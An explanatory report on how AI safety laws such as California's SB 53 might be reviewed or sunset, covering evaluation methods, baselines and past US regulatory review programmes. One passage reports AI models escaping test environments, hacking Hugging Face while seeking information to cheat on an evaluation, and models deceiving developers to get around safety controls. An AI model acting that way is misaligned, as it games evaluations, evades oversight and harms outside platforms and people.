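# Retrospective review and sunset clauses in AI safety regulation

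## What review clauses and sunset clauses are

Retrospective review means studying a law or regulation after it has taken effect to decide whether to keep, change or repeal it. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless someone renews it. Both exist because lawmakers have to guess at a law's effects, and some guesses turn out wrong. Governments have tried versions of both for decades, on subjects as different as hospital paperwork and foreign surveillance. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws on the dangers of the most capable AI systems. The oldest of these laws dates from 2024, so most of their effects on companies, researchers and the public have not happened yet.

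### Statutes and agency rules

How hard a law is to correct depends a good deal on whether it is a statute or an agency rule. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and only the legislature can amend it. An agency rule (Americans also say "regulation") is a binding text that a government agency writes under authority from a statute. Congress delegates rulemaking partly because agencies have the technical expertise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). A valid rule can be as binding as a statute.

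A US agency that wants to change or drop one of its rules normally has to follow the same steps it used to create the rule, because the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text) defines rule making as "formulating, amending, or repealing a rule". The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments (typically for at least 30 days), publishes the final text with its reasons and its answers to the comments, and usually waits another 30 days before the change takes effect. A court can throw out the change if the agency skipped a required step or went beyond the authority its statute gives it. Congress can also repeal an agency's rule, order a new one or cut back the agency's authority, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

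In the EU, the Parliament and the Council of member governments adopt statutes, but the Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether and when to propose an amendment. An EU "regulation" such as the AI Act is a statute in this sense, despite its name. In everyday speech, "rule" covers any binding requirement, whatever kind of text contains it, while "agency rule" is a narrower term.

### The devices

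An impact assessment is a forecast of a rule's costs and benefits, made before officials adopt the rule. US agencies, for instance, must prepare one for any economically significant rule they plan. A retrospective review is a later study of the rule's actual effects. If an agency forecast that a labelling rule would cost manufacturers $10 million a year, a reviewer five years later would examine how much they actually spent and whether the labels helped anyone.

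A rule's actual effects seldom match the forecast exactly. Wiener and Bennear (2019), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, give several reasons: the terms of a rule may change after the forecast, technology and the economy change, several rules apply to the same industry and interact, and experts make mistakes. The studies they cite found some estimates of costs and benefits too high and others too low, so simply lowering a forecast would not correct it.

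A review clause requires a review by a set date but leaves the rule in force whatever happens. Under the template in the European Commission's 2025 "Better regulation" toolbox, the Commission evaluates a law no sooner than five years after it begins to apply and reports the main findings to the Parliament and the Council. Drafters are to leave out any promise of a new proposal afterwards, because the treaties leave that choice to the Commission. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most powerful AI models, requires a yearly review. According to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a state department must recommend whether to update the law's key definitions but has no power to update them itself.

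Legislators do not use the term "review clause" consistently. In 2018 the European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* reported that 32 of 34 recent EU laws had some kind of review clause, and that the EU institutions had no agreed definition of one. One clause called for a full evaluation after three years, while another called only for a report on implementation after ten years.

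*There Goes the Sun*, from the Knee Regulatory Research Center, distinguishes two forms of sunset clause. The first sets an end date for all or part of a single statute. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a US surveillance power, has such a date and was renewed for two years in 2024 (Lauenroth, 2025, *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*). The second, a general sunset law, puts a whole class of public bodies on a schedule. In Texas, a commission reviews state agencies in rotation, holds hearings and makes recommendations, and an agency shuts down automatically if lawmakers fail to act. A law or rule that isn't renewed in time lapses even if nobody wanted it to end.

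The details of sunset clauses vary a lot. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier, who favours sunset clauses for AI law, points out that legislators can choose the length of the trial period, the criteria for judging the law and the majority needed for renewal. They can also choose whether renewal makes the law permanent or starts another trial.

A conditional sunset puts an expiry date on an agency's rule but lets the agency extend it. The term comes from the White House's April 2025 executive order *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, which told energy and environmental regulators to write such dates into their rules. Before a rule expires, the agency must invite comments on the rule's costs and benefits. It may then extend the date as often as it thinks appropriate, but never to a date more than five years away.

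Delegated power is authority a legislature gives an agency or commission to change parts of a law without passing a new one. For example, the statutes behind the EU's 2021–2027 spending programmes let the Commission revise the indicators that measure the programmes' progress. SB 53 gives a state office a much narrower power to accept a federal incident-reporting regime in place of the state's own.

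### From an effect to a new text

For a rule to change because of its effects, someone has to observe an effect, and someone has to attribute it to the rule rather than to something else happening at the time. Someone with authority then has to decide what to do about it, and the legal text has to change.

Suppose a state passes a law to get early warning of AI incidents. The law requires AI companies to report to a safety office, within three days, every case in which one of their models gets into a computer system without permission. But the easiest way for a company to have fewer incidents to report is to look for them less. Over the next three years, several companies cut back the internal tests that used to find such cases, and the state ends up knowing less than it did before the law.

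The office may never notice this, because it counts the reports it receives, and a drop in reports looks like success. The law doesn't require anyone to collect figures on internal testing, so there are none. Such gaps are common. The European Court of Auditors examined 102 EU laws and found that 29 had no clause requiring member states to monitor how the law was working.

Even if a researcher gets the figures and finds that hours of testing have dropped by a third, the reporting duty may not be the cause. Companies may have automated the tests, or a downturn may have reduced their budgets. To attribute the drop to the duty, the researcher needs some idea of what would have happened without it (the counterfactual), for instance from similar companies in a state with no such law. Early reviews are weak on this point. The European Commission warns its staff that a report based on limited data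 can explain only what has happened, not why. A legislature that is told the cause is unknown will probably wait, leaving the rule in place.

Suppose the evidence is good, and the review recommends exempting incidents that a company finds in its own tests. The report goes to a legislative committee that is busy with forty bills and has no duty to respond. The EU's auditors found a similar problem. The Commission routinely sent its reviews to the Parliament and the Council, which seldom responded to it directly.

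A review can fail to change the law even when the committee agrees. The definition of an incident is in the statute, so the safety office cannot change it without a bill. The legislative session ends before the bill passes, and the law is unchanged after four years of work.

If each of the four steps worked 70% of the time, independently of the others, a fault in a rule would lead to a new text only about 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24). This figure is invented, as is the law in the example, but because the probabilities multiply, better data may achieve little where the legislature almost never acts on a review. A rule may also stay unchanged because a reviewer found that it works, in which case keeping it is the right decision. From outside, this can look the same as a failure to fix a faulty rule, since both can leave a report and an unchanged rule.

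### What happens when nobody acts

If the legislature does nothing, a rule with a review clause stays in force, while a rule with a sunset clause expires. If the invented reporting law required a review after four years, the law would remain in force even if the review was highly critical, went unread or never took place. If the law instead had a five-year expiry date, it would lapse unless a renewal bill passed in time, so its opponents would not need to repeal it.

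Frazier likes sunset clauses mainly for this reversal, objecting that laws otherwise become permanent by default. Supporters of the law have to assemble a majority again, and legislators have a reason to open the review, because the law will expire on a known date unless they renew it. But an expiry date doesn't help with the earlier steps of collecting data and establishing cause. A legislature that knows nothing about a law's effects can still renew it without reading it, or let it expire even though it was working. Frazier concedes that an evaluation may leave out critical information, that a temporary law may become permanent anyway, and that a vague clause leaves companies unsure how far to adapt to a law that may soon expire.

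The choice therefore depends partly on whether a legislature would rather risk keeping a bad rule or losing a good one. A lapse of a few months may matter little for a labelling requirement but is more serious for a duty to report dangerous incidents. Under a conditional sunset, the rule still expires by default, but one agency can easily prevent this by extending the date without a vote in the legislature. Delegated power does not change what happens if nobody acts, but it makes amendment quicker because the body that decides on a change can also write it into the text.

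### What AI safety laws regulate

Many of these laws' requirements concern disclosure. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, finds that the California, New York and Illinois statutes all include transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a document explaining how a company checks its models for dangerous abilities and what it does when it finds them. Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish a framework, comply with it and review it every year. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. New York requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, while California's deadlines depend on severity, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Most of the frameworks in that comparison also protect whistleblowers. The EU's AI Act also requires safety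 protocols and reporting for advanced general-purpose models, according to *simple summary of ai safety laws*, an overview on the forum LessWrong. Other proposals would regulate high-risk uses of AI, whatever the size of the model. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) mentions companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decision-making.

A law about the most capable models, or frontier models, must define which models it covers. Capability is hard to measure in advance, so legislators use training computation as a proxy. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law applies to a model. SB 53 sets it at 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips would take nearly four months. Later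 rounds of training on top of the original run count towards the total. New York's RAISE Act now has largely the same scope, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

A compute threshold is convenient because a company can estimate the figure before it starts training, but the threshold goes out of date. As computation gets cheaper, more models that are far from the frontier cross a fixed line, while better training methods can produce dangerous abilities in models below it. In its findings for SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

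### Why the timing is hard for AI

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call the problem an evidence dilemma. Governments risk entrenching ineffective policies if they act early and leaving the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. They write that in the year after SB 53 passed, AI models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases, turning hypothetical risks into documented ones. They propose starting with a law that generates evidence through disclosures that government bodies can check, then drawing on that evidence in later laws. Bailey also defends mandatory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

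Evaluating such a law takes longer than a year. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that an evaluation needs at least three to four years of data on a law in operation. By that standard, nobody could properly evaluate SB 53, which became law in September 2025, before late 2028. Some effects may take longer to appear. Compliance costs could weaken smaller competitors over several rounds of funding, or researchers could gradually move away from topics that involve paperwork. Company lawyers could learn to write safety frameworks that commit to a little less each year, which would be hard to spot in any one year's document. A review in the first year would cover the current technology but come too early to find these effects. By the sixth year a review might find them, but much of its evidence would concern models that companies had already retired.

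## How slow and unintended effects of a rule can be detected

Aldy (2014) points out in *Learning from Experience* that if a regulation begins in 2009 and several of the firms it covers have closed by the end of 2010, the closures alone are not enough to determine whether the regulation or the recession caused them. Slow effects are even harder to attribute, because more other things change in the time they take to appear.

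### Baselines and comparison groups

An evaluator needs a baseline, a measurement of the outcome from before the rule, but agencies often lack a good one. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) reviews nine case studies of rules on pollution, food safety, energy use and similar subjects. In several of them, the agency relied on outdated information about what firms were already doing. In at least one case, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) overlooked pollution cuts that firms had already made under state rules or voluntary programmes. Such errors made both the costs and the benefits of new rules look larger than they were.

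A reviewer of SB 53 could easily make the same mistake by crediting the law with every safety framework now on a company's website, including those that predate it. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives reports under the law, acknowledges on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily.

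Estimating what would have happened without the rule is harder, and Morgenstern considers it the most demanding part of a retrospective study. The cleanest method is to assign the rule at random, as in a drug trial. Aldy describes an experiment by Lacko and Pappalardo (2010), who randomly gave recent mortgage borrowers either the federal disclosure forms then in use or a new prototype, then tested what they understood. Those with the prototype understood far more. A state could test layouts for AI safety frameworks in the same way, and it could recruit thousands of readers even though only a handful of companies write frameworks. It would learn whether people understand the documents, but not whether the companies have become safer.

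Legislators can rarely exempt a random half of an industry from a rule, so evaluators usually look for a comparison group that the rule did not affect. This group can be something other than firms. Morgenstern reports a study by Lutter of a US rule that made egg farmers take measures against *Salmonella enteritidis*, a type of *Salmonella* that occurs almost only in eggs. Lutter compared illnesses from that type with illnesses from other types. The other types are common in poultry and depend on the same risk factors, but the egg rule would not have affected them. Lutter could not rule out that the rule had no effect.

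Reviewers can also compare places with different rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Summary* (2024) of an expert discussion reports that the EPA evaluated its gasoline standards by treating regional rules as quasi-experiments. Such comparisons will be harder for AI. The same few companies offer the same models in every state, and a company that adopts a safety framework because of California's rules is unlikely to run its models less carefully in Texas.

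### Difference-in-differences

Lutter's method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a regulated group with the change in a comparison group over the same period:

effect = (regulated after − regulated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Critics of the invented incident-reporting law described earlier suspect that companies now test their models less. Before the law, the companies it covers ran an average of 900 hours of internal tests a month. Three years later they run 600. Similar companies in a state with no such law went from 600 hours to 500. The effect is (600 − 900) − (500 − 600) = −200 hours. A simple before-and-after comparison would have given an effect of −300 hours, but testing also fell by 100 hours where there was no law, perhaps because of automation.

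This estimate assumes that without the law both groups would have lost the same number of hours. If they would instead have lost the same percentage, the companies covered by the law would have cut their testing by a sixth, as the comparison companies did, from 900 hours to 750. The law would then account for 150 lost hours rather than 200. The four averages are not enough to determine which assumption is better. Figures from several earlier years can help, because they show whether testing in the two groups used to rise and fall together, and whether it did so by the same number of hours or the same percentage.

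A comparison group is also less useful if the rule affects it indirectly. Morgenstern warns of this problem when regulated and unregulated firms compete in the same market. If SB 53 slowed a large developer, a smaller rival not covered by the law might win some of its customers and hire more staff. The gap between the two would then overstate the law's effect on the large developer. Evaluators can choose a comparison group from another industry instead, but those firms will be less similar to the regulated ones.

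Another safeguard is to use two comparison groups with different weaknesses. In 1964 the US extended financial disclosure duties to some companies whose shares traded outside the stock exchanges. In a study that Aldy summarises, Greenstone and colleagues (2006) compared these companies with exchange-listed companies, which already had to disclose, and with small companies that remained exempt. They found that disclosure improved shareholders' returns and the companies' performance.

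Firms may also react before a rule starts. Morgenstern describes a study of habitat protection for endangered species that found some evidence that landowners developed land early to avoid later restrictions. AI developers also had plenty of warning, since California's governor vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Companies could have started adapting during the 2024 debate over SB 1047, so data from 2025 may already include part of SB 53's effect.

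When only one state has acted, an evaluator can compare it with a weighted average of other states, a method called synthetic control. Abadie and colleagues (2010) used this method to study California's tobacco control programme. They chose the weights so that the average matched California's tobacco consumption before the programme began, and took the later gap between California and the average as the programme's effect.

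### Firms on either side of a threshold

If a rule applies only to firms above a certain size, an evaluator can compare firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. Under 1996 amendments to US drinking-water law, suppliers serving more than a set number of people had to send every customer a summary of their violations. Smaller suppliers only had to post the summary in a public place such as a library. A supplier just above the cutoff probably differs little from one just below it, apart from this duty. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), whose study Aldy describes, found that violations fell at the suppliers that had to send the summary to customers.

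This is encouraging for AI laws that rely on disclosure, but water customers receive a list of past violations, whereas a safety framework covers risks that may never materialise. A threshold comparison also reveals little about organisations far from the threshold, such as the largest water supplier or the largest AI developer.

SB 53 has a revenue threshold as well as a compute threshold. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the law's heavier duties fall on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, developers that meet only the compute threshold have to publish a high-level transparency report. A reviewer could in principle compare the safety practices of a developer earning $450 million with those of one earning $550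 million, but there may be only one or two developers that close to the revenue threshold in any year.

Firms can also choose which side of a rule's threshold they fall on. Aldy notes that a utility may build a power plant just small enough to escape a clean-air rule, and that an employer may keep its payroll just below the size at which a labour rule begins. Such firms are no longer a fair comparison for those above the threshold, because they cared most about avoiding the rule. But the avoidance is itself an unintended effect, and an evaluator can often detect it from a cluster of firms just below the threshold.

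### Side effects and forecasts in other fields

In the best-known study of an unintended effect, the economist Sam Peltzman examined in 1975 US rules that required seat belts and other safety equipment in cars. According to Aldy's summary, Peltzman concluded that the equipment reduced deaths among drivers, but that drivers then took more risks and more pedestrians died. The federal standards covered new cars nationwide, so Peltzman had no unregulated state to use as a comparison. He had to project from earlier trends what death rates would have been without the rules, and his result depends heavily on that projection.

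Later researchers disputed the finding. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) had a better comparison, because US states made seat belt use compulsory in different years. They found that wearing belts reduced traffic deaths overall, though by less than the federal government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly. Their result doesn't directly refute Peltzman's, because requiring people to wear belts is different from requiring cars to have them. But it makes it unwise to assume that people will cancel out a safety rule by taking more risks, in cars or elsewhere.

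Howard Gruenspecht (1982) found that costly emission controls raised the price of new cars, so people kept their old, dirtier cars for longer. According to Aldy, this increased air pollution in the first few years of the rule. A reviewer in year two could have condemned a rule that looked much better once the old cars were scrapped. Similarly, if a law made it expensive to release a new AI model, companies might keep an older, less safe one in service.

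An overall figure can hide a rule's unintended effects. The US Acid Rain Program let power plants trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide. Chan and colleagues, whose study is among Morgenstern's nine, found that permits moved from plants west of the Mississippi to plants in the more densely populated east. They estimated that this trading added several billion dollars to the health damage in 2002, compared with each plant keeping to its own permits. A reviewer who looked only at total emissions would have missed this. The estimate covers a single year, so it doesn't show whether trading did harm over the life of the programme.

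Morgenstern also used the nine case studies to make 34 comparisons between the agencies' forecasts and later estimates. A forecast counted as accurate if it came within roughly 25% of the later estimate.

| | Forecast too high | Accurate | Forecast too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Benefits or effectiveness | 10 | 6 | 6 |

This table is weak evidence that rules usually turn out cheaper than expected. Nine of the ten overestimated costs come from two programmes: efficiency standards for five household appliances, and a water-treatment loan scheme in four states. The appliance study also attributes to the standards any technical progress that the government's models did not predict. Researchers proposed most of the cases themselves, and Morgenstern warns against drawing statistical inferences from so few. Underestimates could be very large. For a rule on renewable fuels,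 the prices of tradable credits, which are an upper bound on the cost, exceeded the EPA's cost estimates by as much as 1,400% in 2013.

Harrington and colleagues (2000) did a similar check of about twenty rules. Aldy recounts that they too found agencies had overestimated both total costs and total benefits. But the errors disappeared when they looked at cost and benefit per unit, because the agencies had assumed that every firm would comply and some didn't. A review of an AI law should likewise separate a requirement that doesn't work from one that companies aren't following, since the remedies differ.

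Reviewers can disagree even about how accurate past forecasts were. In 2005 the US Office of Management and Budget examined 47 rules and concluded that agencies tended to overstate benefits relative to costs. A year later, Harrington revised the sample, extended it to 60 case studies, and found the opposite tendency.

### Slow effects to look for in AI

The table below lists six slow effects that AI safety laws might have, with a measure for each and the other explanations an evaluator would need to rule out. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

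| Possible effect | Measure | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Developers keep models just under a compute threshold | Number of new models in bands just below and just above the line, year by year | Price of chips, more efficient training |
| The market becomes more concentrated | Revenue shares, number of new developers reaching the frontier | Cost of data centres |
| Developers relocate | Where they employ researchers, train models and first release them | Energy prices, taxes, immigration rules |
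| Disclosure becomes less candid | Number of specific, checkable commitments in each safety framework | Better drafting, risks that have really gone away |
| Safety staff move to paperwork | Share of their working hours spent on legal reporting | Automation of research, reorganisations |
| Developers release fewer open-weight models | Share of new models with published weights, above and below the threshold | Trade secrecy, fear of misuse |

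As of late 2026, no published study appears to isolate the effect of an AI safety law on any of the six. For relocation, staff time and open-weight releases, there seem to be no figures linked to the laws at all.

Some people have commented on how AI safety rules might affect market concentration, but no one has measured the effect. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports one expert's view that this could help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. Darren Kimura, a chief executive, said that smaller companies may be unable to absorb costs that a large one can. OpenAI said that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". These remarks suggest that strict safeguards are expensive, but OpenAI adopted the measures after incidents with its own models, so their cost can't be used to estimate the cost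 of SB 53.

The companies that never enter a market are the hardest to count. Ryan (2011) studied US air-quality rules for the cement industry, which has few competitors. Aldy notes that the estimated cost of the rules rose substantially once Ryan accounted for their effect on firms' entry into the market. A survey of compliance costs at existing AI developers would also miss a rule's effect on entry.

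Avoidance of a compute threshold should be easier to detect. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, an evaluator could count the models trained with 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations and those trained with 10^26 to 2 × 10^26. If the counts were 7 and 6 in the year before a law and 12 and 2 in the year after, developers would probably be deliberately staying below the threshold. But many training compute figures would have to come from outside estimates, and an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two can put a model in the wrong range.

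Candour may be the easiest of the six to study, because old versions of safety frameworks survive in web archives. Two readers who don't know the date of each document could score how many of its commitments an outsider could check. They would count "we will not release a model that passes test X" but not "we take this risk seriously". If the scores fell faster among companies under SB 53 than among others, that would support the suspicion that lawyers are weakening the documents. Under SB 53, large developers also send Cal OES confidential summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. A state official with access could check whether risks in these summaries are missing from the public documents.

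### Too few companies

AI safety laws cover so few companies that it is hard to rule out chance as the cause of a change in their behavior. Suppose one developer out of ten falls under a rule, and its testing then drops more than any other developer's. An evaluator can check whether this could be luck with a permutation test. The evaluator assumes that the rule had no effect, treats each developer in turn as the regulated one, and counts how many show a drop at least as large as the one observed. Only the regulated developer does, so the p-value is 1 in 10, or 0.1. The p-value could not be lower even if that developer had stopped testing altogether, but researchers conventionally require 0.05 or less.

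The lowest possible p-value falls quickly as the number of regulated developers in the comparison rises. With one regulated developer among twenty, it is 0.05. With two among ten, there are 45 possible pairs, so it is 1/45, or about 0.02. With five among ten, it is 1/252, or about 0.004. In their tobacco study, Abadie and colleagues compared California with 38 other states, so their lowest possible p-value was 1/39, or about 0.026.

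These minimums apply only in the best case, where the regulated companies show the largest changes. They are also calculated as if the regulated companies had been chosen at random, but AI laws deliberately pick the largest. A large developer may have been growing faster than a small one, or cutting different costs, even without the law. If a law covers every frontier developer, no similar unregulated company is left for comparison.

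Counting models instead of companies would not add much independent evidence, because ten models from one developer share the same managers, lawyers and safety team. Phasing in the law would help more. Aldy points out that firms in a later phase can serve as the comparison group for those in the first. Even a one-year delay for half the developers would allow some comparison, though legislators worried about the risks may not want to wait.

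A p-value of 0.1 isn't evidence that a rule had no effect. Legislators can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a journal editor would accept, particularly if internal emails or interviews show that a company reduced its testing because of the law.

### Years without a disaster

The laws aim mainly to prevent catastrophes, and SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Such events are rare, so a few years without one provide very little evidence about how likely they are. Suppose eight developers operate for five years without a catastrophe, which makes 40 developer-years. If each developer's yearly rate is r and the events are independent, the probability of seeing none in n developer-years is e^(−rn). The 95% upper confidence bound on r is the rate that makes this probability 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, rn is about 3 and the bound is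 about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For 40 developer-years the bound is 3/40, or about 7.5% a year for each developer. If ten developers each ran a risk that high, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a single year would be 53%. The true risk may be far lower, but five years without a catastrophe would not show it. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or thirty years with ten developers.

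It is even harder to tell whether a law has reduced the risk. If a law halved the yearly risk per developer from 2% to 1%, the chance of 40 developer-years without a catastrophe would rise from about 45% to about 67%. Such a record is fairly likely with or without the law, so it is hardly any evidence that the law worked. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, but AI models become more capable every year, so years without a catastrophe from older models are a poor guide to the risk from newer ones.

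Evaluators can partly get around this problem by counting smaller, far more common events that might precede a catastrophe, such as a model breaking out of a test environment. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November press release from the Governor of California, mentions "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. If the count fell from 36 separate incidents in one year to 18 in the next, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But the count has to be complete, and someone has to show that fewer escapes mean a lower risk of catastrophe, because companies might have fixed the easy cases and left the dangerous ones.

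### What California's incident reports can show

SB 53 could provide such a count, because it requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. However, the definition leaves out most near misses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that unauthorized access to a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. The National Law Review adds incidents in which a model deceives its own developer to get around safety controls.

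This definition was first seriously tested in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of these events triggered California's law, and that OpenAI revealed its own case. According to Pho, the state said that the Hugging Face hack didn't meet the reporting threshold. So a reviewer who relied only on mandatory reports would have found none of these events.

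The reports that reach Cal OES are fairly sparse. According to the copy of the statute at Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The list does not include how many tests the developer ran or how widely it was using the model. Thirty incidents in a thousand tests would be far more alarming than thirty in a hundred thousand. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state AI laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. A reviewer three years later may be unable to find out why an incident happened.

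Outside researchers will see less than the state does, because the individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES must publish a yearly report of anonymized and aggregated information starting in January 2027, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It doesn't appear to have published any count of the reports it received in 2026. Because there are so few developers, anonymizing the data may mean leaving out the identifying details that researchers would need to compare companies. Cal OES or the attorney general may share the individual reports with the legislature, so a committee could commission a better study than any outsider could carry out.

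In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency recommended expanding incident reporting. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to make sure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. A wider definition of a reportable incident would make the data more useful but harder to compare across years. If Cal OES received 2 reports under the old definition in one year and 30 under a new one in the next, nobody could tell from the totals whether AI had become more dangerous. Cal OES could avoid this by marking which of the 30 would have qualified under the old definition.

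### The baseline that nobody collected

A baseline for SB 53 would have required at least two or three years of figures from before the law, and preferably from before the fight over SB 1047 in 2024. Developers would have had to count every escape, theft of weights and loss of control using the same definitions, and record how many tests they ran. For the slow effects, someone would have had to record how safety staff spent their time, where companies trained their models, and which models they released with open weights. A comparison group would have required similar figures from developers the law does not cover.

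Nobody appears to have collected this systematically. That is normal for new rules, and none of the recent major US rules that Aldy examined came with a plan for later evaluation. A researcher can still reconstruct part of the record from archived frameworks, model releases and published estimates of training computation. Data on staff time is probably lost, unless companies kept detailed timesheets. Companies may still have incident logs from 2024 and 2025, but SB 53's incident reports don't cover them, and companies may routinely delete old logs.

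A legislature could now order developers to preserve those logs and submit yearly totals for 2024 and 2025, using the same definition that applies to new incidents. The totals would be imperfect, since companies found some incidents only because they happened to be looking, but a reviewer in 2029 could compare later figures with them. A state whose law has not yet taken effect can get a better baseline by collecting the first figures before the duties begin.

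## What past review programmes changed

Every US president from Jimmy Carter to Barack Obama told federal agencies to review existing rules. The agencies completed well over a thousand reviews, but they rarely had the baselines or comparison groups needed to measure a rule's effects. Most figures therefore count reviews and amendments, and it is much harder to find out whether the amended rules worked better.

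### Presidential orders from 1978 to 2004

Carter's 1978 order required agencies to review existing rules periodically and consider whether each was still needed, what complaints and burdens it had caused, whether it duplicated other rules, and how far technology or the economy had changed. But Aldy points out that the order set no standard for weighing burdens against benefits. A reviewer who looked only at burdens would worry more about a rule that cost $100 million and brought $10 billion in benefits than about one that cost $10 million and brought $1 million in benefits. The best-known deregulation of the period, of air fares, rail freight and natural gas prices, came largely from Congress.

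Ronald Reagan's 1981 order added the missing standard that a rule's benefits had to outweigh its costs, as far as the law allowed. Twice a year, agencies also had to publish a list of the existing rules they were reviewing, and a task force led by Vice President George Bush looked for rules that duplicated or contradicted each other. The order also included plans for a "regulatory budget" to cap the total cost of rules, but the administration never put one into practice.

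In 1992, President Bush stopped most new rules for 90 days and told agencies to spend the time removing unnecessary burdens from old ones. Eisner and colleagues (1996) surveyed sixteen agencies, and Aldy summarises their findings. Almost all the agencies said they lacked the time and resources for regular reviews. The moratorium freed some staff, but several agencies said 90 days was too short to review a significant rule thoroughly.

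Bill Clinton replaced Reagan's orders in 1993 and gave agencies 90 days to submit a plan for periodic reviews. The most impressive figures came two years later from the National Performance Review, Clinton's project to streamline the government. Teams from several agencies worked outside the usual channels, and the agencies proposed to eliminate 16,000 pages of regulations, which they expected to save about $28 billion a year. These were proposals, and page counts are a poor measure of what a review achieves, since an agency can delete a hundred obsolete pages without affecting anyone or save an industry millions by changing one number. The Congressional Research Service's 2008 report *Reexamining Rules* describes the results of the reviews under Clinton's order as "not very impressive".

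George W. Bush's administration asked the public which rules to reform. It received 71 suggestions in 2001 and 316 after a second call in 2002, which also invited people to propose extending rules. Agencies then began revising about 100 rules.

Aldy concludes that each of these programmes led agencies to repeal or modernise some rules. But the agencies were also revising rules for other reasons, and it is unclear how many of the changes the presidential orders caused.

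### Section 610

In 1980 Congress made periodic review a statutory duty. Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act covers agency rules with "a significant economic impact upon a substantial number of small entities", which are mostly small businesses. The U.S. Code's *Periodic review of rules* requires an agency to review each such rule within ten years of publishing it and decide whether to keep, amend or repeal it. The agency must consider five factors, which closely resemble Carter's, and publish a list each year of the rules it is about to review. A rule stays in force even if the agency never reviews it.

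The Act doesn't define "significant economic impact" or "substantial number", so agencies largely decided for themselves which rules they had to review. The Congressional Research Service describes several narrow readings:

- Some agencies set a high threshold for a significant impact, so few of their rules qualified.
- Some argued that the burden came from the underlying statute and not from the rule that implemented it.
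- Some attributed the burden to the states that carried out federal standards.
- Some thought that amending a rule might restart the ten-year clock, in which case a small change every decade would postpone the review forever.

The EPA once concluded that a rule costing more than 5,000 small businesses over $5,000 each did not have a significant impact on a substantial number of them. In 1996 Congress amended the Regulatory Flexibility Act to strengthen it. Over the next two and a half years, the EPA certified that 96% of its proposed rules would not have such an impact, nearly 20 percentage points more than before. The amendments may therefore have unintentionally reduced the number of rules that agencies had to review. The Department of Transportation, by contrast, reasoned that a rule's impact can change a great deal in ten years, so it examined all of its rules to see which ones now qualified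 for review.

Many agencies did very little. In 1992 an official at the Small Business Administration asked at least 83 departments and agencies how they were carrying out section 610. Of the 55 that replied, only 13 had published the review plan the Act required in 1981. Most of the other 42 said none of their rules had a significant impact on small entities.

The Congressional Research Service checked again in 2004, using the federal government's twice-yearly agenda of forthcoming rules. The June edition listed 416 planned actions that would affect small entities and 35 upcoming section 610 reviews. The December edition listed 408 planned actions and 31 reviews, but only four of the reviews were new. The Department of Commerce expected to issue dozens of rules affecting small entities and announced no reviews. The Service concluded that agencies appeared to be reviewing less than 10% of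 their rules that affect small entities. This estimate is rough because it compares reviews of old rules with plans for new ones. A better estimate would need a complete list of the rules due for review, which nobody had.

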